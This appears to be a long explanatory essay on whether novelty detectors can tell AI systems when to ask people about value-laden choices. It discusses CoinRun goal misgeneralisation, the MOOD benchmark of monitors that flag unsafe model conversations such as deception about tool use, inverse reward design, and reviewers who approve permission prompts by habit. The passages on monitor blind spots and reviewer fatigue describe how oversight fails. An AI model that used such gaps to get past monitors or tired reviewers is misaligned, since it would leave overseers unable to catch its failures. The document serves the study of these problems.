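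The second helper also shows that a high reward is weak evidence that a system has detected ambiguity. It performed well by asking in places where help was often useful, even though its questions didn't depend on whether the goal was the coin or the wall.

### Later results and a guarantee that depends on distance

In a follow-up study by Pavel Czempin, Trinh and colleagues, the mentor responded to a request for help by taking control for the rest of the level, instead of choosing one action as in the earlier study. This description comes from Plaut, who worked on both studies. His research agenda lists the paper as under submission in 2026 and available on request.

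Deep-SVDD and a detector based on an ensemble of networks did no better than randomly deciding at the start of each level whether to hand control to the mentor. Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asked the mentor for help when softmax confidence was low. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability q at each step, so the chance that it had asked by step t was 1 − (1 − q)ᵗ.

This second rule depends only on time. If q is 0.005, for example, an agent that finishes a level in 100 steps has a 39 per cent chance of asking for help, while one still playing after 1,000 steps has a 99 per cent chance. An agent that goes past the coin and waits at the wall will therefore almost certainly ask eventually.

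The change in the mentor's role may also explain why softmax confidence did better than before. In the first study, if the agent asked at the wall, the mentor could choose one step back towards the coin, but the agent could then turn around again. In the follow-up, the mentor could go back and collect the coin after a single question at the wall.

Both methods benefit because reaching the wall does no harm. Plaut acknowledges this for the time-based rule and suggests changing CoinRun so that the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal, which would make a late question useless. He also notes that all the methods were only moderately successful. He suggests that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those that OOD researchers usually study.

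More encouragingly, Plaut and his collaborators proved that an agent can perform nearly as well as its mentor over the long run while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps, even when some mistakes are irreparable. The agent follows a standard learning algorithm but asks for help in situations unlike any it has experienced. Like the earlier argument about precedents, the proof assumes that experience is a better guide to nearby situations than to distant ones.

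The proof also requires the agent to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. In his example, two spots on X-rays measure 3 mm and 3.1 mm. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, an ordinary measure of size would treat them as similar when they should be far apart. Plaut regards it as an open question whether existing detectors measure a suitable distance. In CoinRun, the distances computed from the agent's features apparently weren't suitable, because moving the coin barely changed them.

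### How features can omit what decides between goals

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases like CoinRun, where training can't distinguish between two goals. This ambiguity can affect an agent's features as well as its goal. In the standard CoinRun levels, an agent that can locate the obstacles and enemies can get the full reward by going right. Information about the coin's position wouldn't improve its actions, so training does little to make the network represent it.

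If the features omit the coin completely, no detector that uses them can respond when it moves. Suppose a screen image x shows a coin in the middle of a level, and x′ shows the same scene without it. If their features f(x) and f(x′) are equal, then s(f(x)) = s(f(x′)) for any score s computed from features. This applies to the Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance, Deep-SVDD on the agent's features and every score based on logits.

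The same thing could happen to the house-sitter's robot. Suppose all the family letters in its training data were on writing paper and all the old newspapers were on newsprint. The network could sort them perfectly by paper type, without representing handwriting. The newspaper with the grandmother's letter in its margins would then have the same features as any other old newspaper, so its distance from the training examples would be small, and the robot would throw it out with high confidence.

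The rival goals agree on every training example, so the labels or rewards alone can't make the network keep the feature that distinguishes them. The network might drop that feature, but it might also keep it, since networks can retain information they don't need.

Developers can add examples on which the goals disagree, as Shah and colleagues did by moving the coin within the last fifth of the level. The network then needs to represent the coin to get the reward. But those rewards also show that the coin is the goal, so the examples that make the ambiguity detectable also resolve it. To detect an ambiguity nobody anticipated, a network would have to learn the relevant feature in some other way.

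One way to make a network's features cover more of what is on the screen is to learn from images without rewards, as the ACE agent in *CoinRun* (2023) did when it kept learning on levels with moved coins. Another is to train the network on a much wider range of images. Such features would probably represent the coin, but also the background pattern, the colour of the ground and the position of every monster. A distance computed from all of these could change more when a level has a new background than when the coin moves.

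## New options whose value is settled

A new background in CoinRun doesn't change whether the agent should collect the coin. In more serious choices too, an option may be unlike anything people have met before and still be plainly good or bad, because a judgment they have already made covers it.

### A new poison and a new vaccine

Suppose a chemist creates a new poison and asks an AI system to help slip it into a business partner's tea. The value of this option is settled, even though nobody has ever judged the use of this poison. People condemn murder for what it does to the victim, whatever the means, so they did not have to reconsider whether it was wrong when someone invented the gun.

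Suppose a company develops a vaccine from a kind of molecule that no earlier medicine contained. Large trials show that it prevents a deadly disease and has only mild side effects, and regulators approve it under their usual rules. A clinic asks an AI system whether to offer the vaccine to adults who want it. This choice is also settled, because the vaccine meets the accepted standards, which apply to new kinds of vaccine too. Making the vaccine compulsory would be a separate, contested choice.

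A perfect novelty detector would flag both requests. But the system should refuse the first and agree to the second, and it doesn't need to consult anyone about values in either case.

A new molecule could still have unforeseen effects, such as a rare side effect that the trials were too small to reveal. But that is uncertainty about facts, which doctors can reduce by monitoring patients, and the standards already specify how much evidence is enough. Novelty would raise a value question if the standards gave no clear answer. This might happen with a vaccine that did little for the children who received it and mainly protected their grandparents.

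An AI system might also fail to recognise that an old judgment applies. If every poisoning in its training data involved arsenic, it could have learned that arsenic is bad rather than that murder is bad. Asking would then be better than guessing, but the system would need to ask because of a gap in its training, since people had already settled that murder is bad.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

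*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measures how often novelty detectors flag harmless new inputs. Its benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), tests monitors that read a language model's conversations and flag the unsafe ones. The usual monitor is a guard model, a language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe.

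Existing guard models have trained on so many known failures that it is hard to find one they haven't seen. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on about 85,000 conversations that left out several known kinds of failure. They then tested the monitors on seven sets of the omitted failures, ranging from extreme flattery to deception about the use of software tools.

To measure false alarms, they machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The originals resembled the safe conversations in the training set, so the main change was the language. This is a covariate shift, because a harmless joke is still harmless in translation.

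Feng and colleagues added a weighted novelty score to the guard model's score. They made the weight as large as they could without reducing recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. They then set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of familiar safe conversations. These are the results for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters:

| Monitor | Average recall on unseen failures | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
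|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard model and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard model and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard model, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard model and Mahalanobis distance, with 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Adding the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's internal features lie from those of safe training examples, raised the monitor's recall by six percentage points. It also made the monitor flag 98.4 per cent of harmless conversations in Swahili, which were unfamiliar, compared with 1 per cent of familiar safe conversations. A low false positive rate on familiar data therefore does not guarantee a low rate on new data.

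In one of the seven sets, the model wrote code with security flaws, and the same monitor flagged only 1.8 per cent of those conversations. The change of language apparently moved the features much further than the flaws did.

The gain in recall is still useful. In another family of models, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and both novelty detectors slightly outperformed one about 20 times its size that had neither. But Feng and colleagues were looking for unsafe behaviour, and most of the failures in their benchmark are plainly bad. The benchmark therefore tests whether novelty indicates danger, not whether it indicates a value question that people would need to answer.

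### What twenty approved examples change

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can add harmless anomalies to the training data so that these no longer count as unfamiliar. When they gave the Mahalanobis detector 20 safe Swahili conversations, the share of Swahili conversations it flagged fell from 98.4 to 7.6 per cent, with no loss of recall on the seven sets of failures.

This remedy requires someone to know that the new cases are harmless. Feng and colleagues knew because they had translated conversations already labelled safe. A developer who found a new kind of conversation after release would first need people to read some examples, and here the readers would have to understand Swahili.

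The examples also affect the scores of cases that nobody has checked. As a simplified example, suppose that on one feature, a detector's 980 familiar examples are centred on 0 with a variance of 1. A conversation at 100 then has a squared distance from the mean, divided by the variance, of 10,000. The developer adds 20 approved examples centred on 100, also with a variance of 1. The overall mean moves to 2 and the variance rises to 197, so the scaled squared distance of a conversation at 100 falls to about 49. If thousands of other features contribute to the score, a contribution of 49 may go unnoticed.

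The squared distance falls equally for every conversation at 100, whether or not it is harmless. Even a conversation at −100, which resembles neither group, now has a squared distance of only about 53, because the 20 examples have made the detector less sensitive to this feature in both directions.

Adding training data can make ambiguous cases look familiar to a detector. A couple might ask in Swahili whether to serve meat at their wedding. Before developers added Swahili conversations to the training data, the detector would probably have flagged this question along with nearly everything else in Swahili. Afterwards, it would probably let the question through. Similarly, if developers added 20 approved vaccines to the training data, the vaccine that mainly protects grandparents might look as ordinary as the others. MOOD has no set of harmful or disputed Swahili conversations, so it doesn't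 measure how often adding data hides such cases.

A system that asks less over time has to apply some answers to new cases. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent that doesn't constantly ask its mentor for help is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Their agent can ask less and less often if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and if, as in the guarantee described earlier, experience is a good guide to similar situations. The Swahili remedy also relies on similarity, but similarity in language is poor evidence of similarity in value.

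### The robot and the lava

A system could also avoid unfamiliar options without asking anyone. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that has this effect. In the paper's example, an engineer designs a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she rewards it for keeping off the grass and arriving quickly. The robot then encounters lava. Her reward function doesn't penalize lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight in.

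Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward function as evidence of what she wants, not as a complete definition. Let w be a list of weights, one for each type of terrain, and φ a list of how many cells of each type a route crosses. The reward for the route is w·φ. Given Alice's chosen weights w̃, the probability that w is what she really wants is

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here P(w) is the robot's prior belief, φ̃ is the average terrain count for the routes that Alice's weights produce in the training world, and β measures how well she designs rewards. Z(w) sums exp(β w·φ) over the behaviour that each reward function she could have written would produce in that world.

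The training world has no lava, so the lava count is zero on every route. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in both the exponential and Z(w), and Alice's choice provides no information about it. If the prior treats the weights as independent, seeing her reward function doesn't change the robot's belief about the lava weight.

The robot then samples several possible lists of weights and chooses the route with the best worst-case score. Suppose each dirt cell subtracts 1 point and the sampled weights for an unseen terrain range from −10 to 10. A direct route crosses six dirt cells and one unseen cell, so its worst score is −16. A detour over ten dirt cells scores −10, so the robot takes the detour.

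The detour is the right choice if the unseen cell is lava. But if the cell is a paving stone that loses the robot 1 point, as dirt does, the direct route would score −7. The robot still takes the detour, because the training world had no paving stones either and the sampled weights are the same. It would cross the unseen cell only if the detour were longer than 16 cells.

A cautious planner avoids harmless new terrain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their robot would also avoid good things, "like a giant pot of gold". Their experiments counted how often the robot entered lava, which was the only new terrain, so a robot that avoided everything unfamiliar would have scored perfectly. The researchers suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions.

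How much the robot avoids depends on the kind of caution it uses. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as choosing actions whose possible rewards have low variance. Suppose a pot of gold is worth somewhere between 50 and 150 points. A planner that only minimised variance would prefer a certain reward of 1 point, even though the gold is worth at least 50. A planner that maximised the worst-case reward would take the gold.

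The robot also needs a reference point for comparing rewards. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of its starting position to zero, the robot tended to stay put when it was very uncertain. They got the best results by using the average terrain counts from training as the reference point, which favors routes like those in training.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, proved a more general result for an idealised agent that considers its most probable models of the world and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. For any event in a suitable class, designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that it almost certainly never causes that event for the first time. The theorem covers good events, such as the first release of a life-saving vaccine, as well as bad ones, such as the first use of a new poison.

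Cohen and Hutter's agent can still hand a decision to a human mentor, who may do something new. The agent is more likely to defer when it estimates that the mentor could achieve much more than its own cautious policy would. Beneficial new options can therefore still be taken, but only if the mentor is available and recognises them.

### The costs of false alarms and misses

Feng and colleagues argue that extra false alarms may be worth accepting to catch catastrophic failures. Suppose a company handles 100,000 conversations, of which 98,900 are familiar and safe, 1,000 are harmless conversations in Swahili and 100 are failures of unseen kinds. At the rates in MOOD, adding the Mahalanobis distance would catch six more failures and cause 984 more false alarms, or 164 for each extra failure caught. That is worthwhile if a false alarm takes two minutes of a reviewer's time and a missed failure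 could kill someone.

But the company might get the same benefit without a novelty detector. When Feng and colleagues let the guard model flag 2 per cent of familiar safe conversations instead of 1 per cent, its average recall rose to 44.1 per cent. If the guard model still flagged no harmless Swahili, it would cause 1,978 false alarms in this example, compared with 1,973 for the combined monitor. The novelty detector has a clearer advantage if harmless novelties are rarer or if the company can accept more false alarms. At the 2 per cent threshold, the combined monitor's average recall was 56.3 per cent.

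For value questions, the argument that false alarms do little harm can also justify asking about familiar choices. Let F be the harm from a needless question and M the harm from missing an ambiguous choice. Asking is worthwhile when the probability of ambiguity is greater than F/(F + M). In the earlier household, 10 per cent of new choices were ambiguous, so asking about all of them is worthwhile if M is more than 9 times F. About 5.3 per cent of familiar choices were ambiguous, so the assistant should ask about those too if M is more than about 18 times F. If novelty is the assistant's only signal of ambiguity, that signal is useful only when M/F is between 9 and 18. In the office, where novelty was a much better guide to ambiguity, the range was 0.25 to 94.

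These calculations assume that people answer every question with equal care. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) instead treats human attention as a limited resource. A reviewer who has already approved 300 routine actions may approve a malicious one by habit, while one who receives only five requests can read each carefully.

Coding agents often ask users for permission before running commands, and the users' responses provide some evidence of this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of the permission prompts in its coding agent. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless. But according to the software blog Hyrax, people in an Anthropic test stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. They stopped about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more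 prompts.

Other users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that 80 of the 290 reports it analysed involved users who had let their agents act without asking. The alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

Questions about values might hold people's attention better than requests to run a command. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans the coding agent proposes, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than individual prompts. But this is a reason to ask fewer and better questions, and needless alarms about novelty would add unnecessary ones.

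Even a modest loss of attention among reviewers could cancel the benefit of a novelty detector. In the example with 100,000 conversations, adding the Mahalanobis distance roughly doubles the number of alarms. If the extra alarms reduced reviewers' chance of recognising a real failure by more than about 13 per cent, they would stop fewer failures than with the guard model alone, because the figure for the guard model alone (38.8) is about 13 per cent lower than the figure with both (44.8).

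A false alarm wastes the reviewer's time, and it also harms users if the system blocks the option or waits for an answer. If a company blocked every flagged conversation, Swahili speakers would lose almost all access to the service because developers had left Swahili out of the training data.

Asking only about important choices can reduce the burden. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft has argued for sending human reviewers only the actions that are uncertain or have a higher impact. This could spare reviewers many harmless conversations in Swahili, but they would still have to approve the new vaccine. If the vaccine would save 50 lives a day, 350 people would die because of a week's wait for review, whereas delaying the poisoner's request would do no harm.

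## Familiar choices whose value is contested

A detector that holds up a new vaccine can let through a question that people have argued about for decades.

### Why disputes look familiar

The hospital example suggested that disagreement can make a question more common in text. A crude model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose people write about a question only after meeting someone who disagrees with them. If a share p of people hold one view and the rest hold another, two people chosen at random disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 0.5 for an evenly divided question and about 0.04 for one on which 98 per cent agree. If both questions come up equally often, the divided one produces about 13 times as much writing.

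On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, users describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 22,451 posts from half a year, with 684,360 replies. Language models train heavily on this forum, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each story without the forum's jargon. They then had the model classify three times whether each retelling seemed to come from the forum. It classified about 93 per cent of the stories as forum posts at least once. This suggests that such conflicts look familiar even in new words, although the result isn't a novelty score.

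An engineer can't detect contested values by reversing the detector to flag the most familiar inputs. That would also flag text about football scores and the weather, which is common but seldom involves a dispute over values. It would also miss disputes that leave almost no text because they concern a single family or because people are ashamed to discuss them.

### Assisted dying under each kind of detector

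Suppose the hospital's AI system operates where the law allows doctors to prescribe a lethal drug to a dying patient but doesn't require them to. A doctor asks the system whether to grant a patient's request for the drug. People who understand every detail of the case still disagree about what the doctor should do.

A density detector would probably not flag the question, because such questions are common. It would be more likely to flag a request from the patient to turn her bed so that she could watch an eclipse, although nobody would object to that.

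A feature-distance detector would pass the request too. If the training data include 5,000 questions about end-of-life care, the request's tenth-nearest neighbour is probably very close. Thousands of people have already asked about cases between "medical care" and "killing", so the request doesn't fall in an empty region.

Energy is also likely to be low because the subject is familiar. Large logits for both "agree" and "refuse" would lower it slightly further, as they did for the grandmother's newspaper.

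Whether softmax confidence flags the question depends on the labels. A classifier that sorts questions by subject might be 99 per cent confident that this question concerns end-of-life care. If the labels are the past decisions of an ethics committee that refused 95 per cent of such requests, the classifier will be about 95 per cent confident in refusal, which reflects the committee's habits. Only a classifier trained on individual opinions would be close to 50 per cent confident and flag the question.

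In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked 28 language models about a similar case, in which their mother is terminally ill, in constant pain and asking for help to end her life. GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2 each refused to help at least 75 per cent of the time. A system that consulted people only when its confidence fell below 0.70 would have refused without consulting anyone. The models may have refused because helping a relative to die is a crime in many countries, but their answers alone don't show this.

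### Disagreement, uncertainty and wording

Research on models and moral dilemmas can confuse three things, any of which can occur without the others. Human disagreement is how people divide over a choice. A model's uncertainty is how evenly its answers divide when someone repeats a question word for word. Its sensitivity to phrasing is how much its answers change when someone rewords the question.

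Scherrer and colleagues designed their survey, MoralChoice, to separate uncertainty from sensitivity to phrasing. It contains 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, such as the one about the dying mother, and 687 low-ambiguity ones, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian. Each scenario offers two actions. They asked each model about every scenario in six forms, which combined three question templates with two orders of the options. They sampled ten answers per form for the high-ambiguity scenarios and five per form for the low-ambiguity ones.

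Action entropy applies the entropy formula from the experiment with ambiguous digits to the shares of answers that choose each action. With logarithms to base 2, an even split scores 1. Question-form consistency measures how similar the shares are across the six forms. It equals 1 minus the average divergence between each form's shares and the shares for all the forms together. Three invented models show how the measures differ:

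| Answers to the six forms | Average entropy within a form | Consistency | Entropy of all answers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half "assist" and half "refuse" on every form | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always "assist" on three forms, always "refuse" on the other three | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always "refuse" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The entropy of all the answers together equals the average entropy within a form, plus 1 minus the consistency. The last column alone makes the models in the top two rows look equally undecided, but one of them gives the same answer every time within a form and switches answers when the wording changes.

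On the low-ambiguity scenarios, most of the 28 models chose the commonsense action, but several of the smallest had high entropy. Three small OpenAI models had high entropy because they answered each form of the question confidently but gave conflicting answers when the template or the order of the options changed. The small models from Google and BigScience, an open research project, were uncertain under every form of the question.

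On the high-ambiguity scenarios, most models were uncertain, but seven had a clear preference. Their average entropy was about 0.7, which corresponds to a split of roughly 80 to 20. The seven included GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, and most were among the largest in their families. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences gave some of these models preferences that carried over to ambiguous cases. They didn't test this, though their explanation is consistent with how training on majority labels raises confidence.

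All 28 models in the survey are now old, but a more lasting limitation is that annotators never voted on which action was better in the high-ambiguity scenarios. The researchers wrote 100 of these scenarios themselves, used an OpenAI model to produce 2,000 more, and decided which to keep. Annotators recorded which moral rules each action broke. For the low-ambiguity set, GPT-4 wrote 1,142 scenarios, and three paid annotators judged whether one action was clearly better in each scenario that passed a first check.

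The "high ambiguity" label is the researchers' judgment, and some of their examples look settled. In one, a student must decide whether to accept paid help with a final paper from a friend who has already completed several for other people, which few teachers would consider a dilemma. A model that firmly declines may be right, so its low entropy there doesn't show that it failed to notice disagreement.

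### Stories about bad smells

Words that have nothing to do with a choice can still affect a model's answer. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 30 short texts and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. A text might describe a picnic or a foul smell. The researchers put each text before a MoralChoice scenario and joined the two with the word "Later". They measured how likely the model was to choose the action that followed a moral rule over the one that broke it.

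With Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, unpleasant texts lowered this probability by more than 30 percentage points on average, even in the low-ambiguity scenarios. A drop from 0.95 to 0.65 would lead a detector with a threshold of 0.70 to flag a settled choice as doubtful because the added text described a bad smell. But pleasant and neutral texts also lowered this model's scores. In all four models, the average drop with unpleasant texts was at most a little over 10 points larger than with neutral texts, so much of the effect came from adding a story of any kind.

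Larger systems may be steadier, since the effects on GPT-4.1 were not statistically significant on two further sets of everyday judgments. Images had much less influence than texts, shifting the probability by less than 2 points. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help. Letting them reason before answering reduced the effect but didn't remove it. One possible reason appears in Qwen3-4B's written reasoning, which addressed what a person in a bad mood would be likely to do instead of what the person ought to do.

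Sensitivity to phrasing does partly track ambiguity, however. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of models on 2,939 dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole. Small edits to the text reversed 7.5 per cent of verdicts, hardly more than changed when the models answered the same question again. Retelling the story from another point of view reversed 24.3 per cent. The reversals were concentrated in morally ambiguous cases. Similarly, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of 13 models that classify texts, found most of them significantly more sensitive to small changes in the prompt when human readers disagreed about the text.

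An answer that changes with the narrator's viewpoint is some evidence of disagreement, but the change of viewpoint can also alter what a reader infers about the facts. If a woman describes a dinner her husband missed, readers may assume that he forgot, but if he tells the story, they may assume that he was stuck at work. A model that changes its verdict between the two versions may be making a reasonable guess about why he missed dinner.

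### People who are torn

An even vote can come from two firm camps or from people who are each undecided. In *CLASH*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recognise when a person is undecided. They collected 345 high-stakes dilemmas from fields such as medicine, business and journalism, and wrote 11 descriptions of a character for each. In some, the character gives equal weight to the reasons for and against an action, while in others the character feels the pull of both but puts one first. The model has to answer "Yes", "No" or "Ambiguous" when asked whether the character would find the action acceptable.

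If "Ambiguous" is treated as a flag, the results give each model's recall and an upper limit on its false positive rate among characters who have a priority:

| Model | Share of torn characters recognised | Largest possible share of decided characters called "Ambiguous" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-123B | 62.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 51.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 | 24.1% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 12.5% | 3.0% |

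Random guessing among the three answers would correctly identify a third of the torn characters, and GPT-5 and DeepSeek-3.1 identified fewer than that, although they did extremely well on the characters with a priority. Some models' reasoning included doubt that was missing from their final answers. In one case, a character had to choose between respecting a customer's consent and saving a colleague's job. Qwen3-32B wrote that the answer might be no, then that the character might see the action as a necessary evil, and finally answered "No". These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

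CLASH tests whether a model can recognise a conflict that someone has already described. It doesn't measure human disagreement. Three students who labelled the answers without knowing the intended ones agreed almost perfectly, because the descriptions state what each character values. Recognising a described conflict would help with the grandmother's newspaper, where the owner's two instructions are known. With assisted dying, most people on either side may be sure of their view, so a model could recognise every torn character and still fail to detect that people disagree.

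### Predicting how people will divide

A more direct approach is to ask a model how people would vote. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on posts that several people had labelled for hate speech or emotion, and on pairs of chatbot answers that several people had compared. They tried 60 set-ups, varying the model's size, its use of reasoning, the examples in the prompt and how the model expressed its prediction.

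If a share p of people choose a label, the variance of their answers is p(1 − p), which is greatest at an even split. Ni and colleagues measured the correlation between this variance and the one the model predicted. They also trained small models directly on thousands of items that each had several human labels. These are the best correlations for each approach:

| What people judged | Large language model | Small model trained on human labels |
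|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Negative emotion | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Positive emotion | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Which chatbot answer is more helpful | 0.23 | 0.02 |

These signals are real but weak. Even a correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30 per cent of the variation in how much people disagree.

The researchers then looked at the most divided items, on which between a third and a half of people rejected the majority label. The language models' errors on these items, averaged over model sizes, ranged from 19 to 29 percentage points, depending on the task and the set-up. Always guessing 50 per cent would have been more accurate, missing the true share by at most 17 points, but it couldn't have distinguished these items from the rest.

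In 95 per cent of comparisons, asking models for a percentage gave a better correlation with human disagreement than sampling repeated answers did, although sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label. MoralChoice relied on sampling, so its models may have had more information about human disagreement than their answers showed.

Ordinary chat models predicted disagreement better when they reasoned first. But models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, beat comparable chat models in only 18 per cent of comparisons on the most divided items. In most of the examples Ni and colleagues read closely, the reasoning-trained models assumed everyone would apply the labelling guidelines the same way.

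Good calibration doesn't ensure that a model's confidence reflects how much people disagree. Ni and colleagues imagine an item on which people split 60 to 40. A model that predicts the majority label with 100 per cent confidence is correct and has no calibration error, but its confidence gives no sign that 40 per cent of people chose differently.

Russo and colleagues studied moral verdicts directly, rather than emotion labels. From the forum posts they kept 1,618 retold dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, and asked each of ten models for as many verdicts as people had given. The models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, the GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts was off by about 34 percentage points, equivalent to a split of 84 to 16 where people divided 50 to 50. Even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".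 A system that relied on such samples would be most misleading when people are closely divided, which is when it most needs to flag a choice.

### What a split vote can mean

All these tests treat human votes as the standard, but a split vote doesn't always show that people's values differ. In Ashby, 52 per cent of residents would let dogs off the lead. Suppose everyone wants to protect the park's nesting birds, and 52 per cent believe that dogs don't disturb them. A wildlife survey could then settle the matter. Alternatively, everyone might accept that dogs disturb the birds a little, while 48 per cent think this matters more than the dogs' freedom. The vote would be the same, but a wildlife survey wouldn't change it.

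A follow-up question can show whether people disagree about the facts or about how much the harm matters. If they disagree about the facts, support should rise to nearly 100 per cent when the town asks how they would vote if dogs did no harm to the birds. If they weigh the same harm differently, they should remain divided when the town asks them to suppose that the harm is exactly what the survey found. Many real disputes would involve both kinds of disagreement, and voters seldom say which kind theirs is unless asked. The forum's users can reply that they need more information, but that verdict and two other minor ones together made up only 1.4 per cent of those Russo and colleagues collected. Readers may fill in missing details in different ways without noticing.

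Careless answers can make people seem divided when they mostly agree. Suppose 98 per cent of people favour one of two options, but one voter in five answers at random. Each voter then has an 11.6 per cent chance of voting against the favoured option. In a panel of five, at least two people will vote against it about 11 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent if everyone answers carefully. To limit such errors, Ni and colleagues counted an item as highly divided only if at least two people rejected the majority label. Small panels can also fail to reveal real disputes. If the population divides 60 to 40, no more than one person in a panel of five will disagree with the panel's majority about 42 per cent of the time.

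Two readers might disagree about whether a text appeals to loyalty only because one of them didn't notice the appeal. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) analysed more than 250,000 labels recording whether a text expressed a moral value such as fairness or loyalty. They estimated that people missed about 53 per cent of the moral content on average, while three language models missed about 19 per cent. But the task was to detect moral language, which is different from deciding what is right. The researchers' statistical model also assumes that each text has one true label, so it treats every disagreement as somebody's mistake. Under the same assumption, a split vote on assisted dying would be treated as a settled choice that many voters got wrong, even though its value is contested.

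A unanimous vote can mislead as well. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the verdicts and reasons of people and language models. Three leading models matched the majority verdict about 88 to 89 per cent of the time, yet on questions of duty, the principles they selected overlapped with those people selected by only 0.235 on a scale from 0 to 1. Voters can also agree for different reasons. A whole family might vote to hold a wedding in the village hall, some because it is cheap and others because a grandmother can reach it. If the price doubles, the earlier vote no longer shows what the family wants.

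### Disputes nobody listed

One reply is that familiar disputes need no detector, because developers already know about them and can list them. This reply works well for assisted dying, where a rule that sends every such question to a person is easy to implement, works from the first day and doesn't depend on how familiar the question looks. Some of the commercial models in MoralChoice already declined to answer a few scenarios, though a simple instruction in the prompt made them answer.

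The list works less well for the quarrels on the forum. In one post, someone asks whether they are wrong not to pay for their brother's graduate school. No list of public controversies would include that question, and adding "money between relatives" would cover many requests that nobody disputes. The forum's dilemmas are spread almost evenly over the range from an even split to near-complete agreement, so readers often agree even about personal conflicts that someone bothered to post.

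The household assistant from earlier faces 500 contested choices among its 9,500 familiar ones. If a list of public controversies caught 40 of them, its recall would be 8 per cent. Adding "money between relatives" to the list might cover another 600 requests, of which 90 are contested. Recall would rise to 26 per cent, but the assistant would also ask 510 needless questions. Developers would also need a different list for each place, since dogs belong on Ashby's list and fireworks on Barton's.

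Developers could instead write a general description, such as "requests that an affected person might reasonably resent", and have a language model apply it. This would cover cases nobody had thought of, but the model would again have to predict disagreement, with the weaknesses that Ni and Russo found. It would also need information about the disagreement. "Cancel my monthly payment to Daniel" is an ordinary instruction to a banking assistant. If Daniel is the user's brother and the payment covers the fees the user promised him, the evidence of a dispute is in old messages between them, and no list or prediction based on the instruction alone could reveal it.

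## Unprecedented options described in familiar words

The instruction to cancel Daniel's payment looked ordinary because people cancel payments every day. An option that nobody has ever faced can look just as ordinary when it is described in familiar words, because a detector that reads text can only score the description.

### What can be new about a description

Most long sentences are new strings, meaning sequences of words that nobody has written before, and most of them describe nothing unusual. Probably nobody has ever written "Please give the umbrella I found beside the fish counter to Mrs Okafor's nephew", but people have always returned lost property.

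A new combination, such as a string quartet playing in a car wash, joins familiar concepts that people have seldom or never put together. A new kind of option is one that nobody could choose before, so past judgments may not cover it.

A new kind of option can be described in familiar words. Suppose a company could run a working copy of a dead person's brain, and its receptionist asked a visitor, "Would you like to speak to your grandmother?" Families have used that sentence for centuries, but the option would be new. A language model assigns probabilities to sentences, so it would probably score the question as ordinary.

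### How an average hides three words

If a language model gives a token the probability p, based on the tokens before it, the token's surprisal is −log p. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token with a probability of 8 per cent has a surprisal of about 2.5 nats, and one with a probability of 1 in 3,000 has a surprisal of about 8. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over all N tokens in a text:

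perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)).

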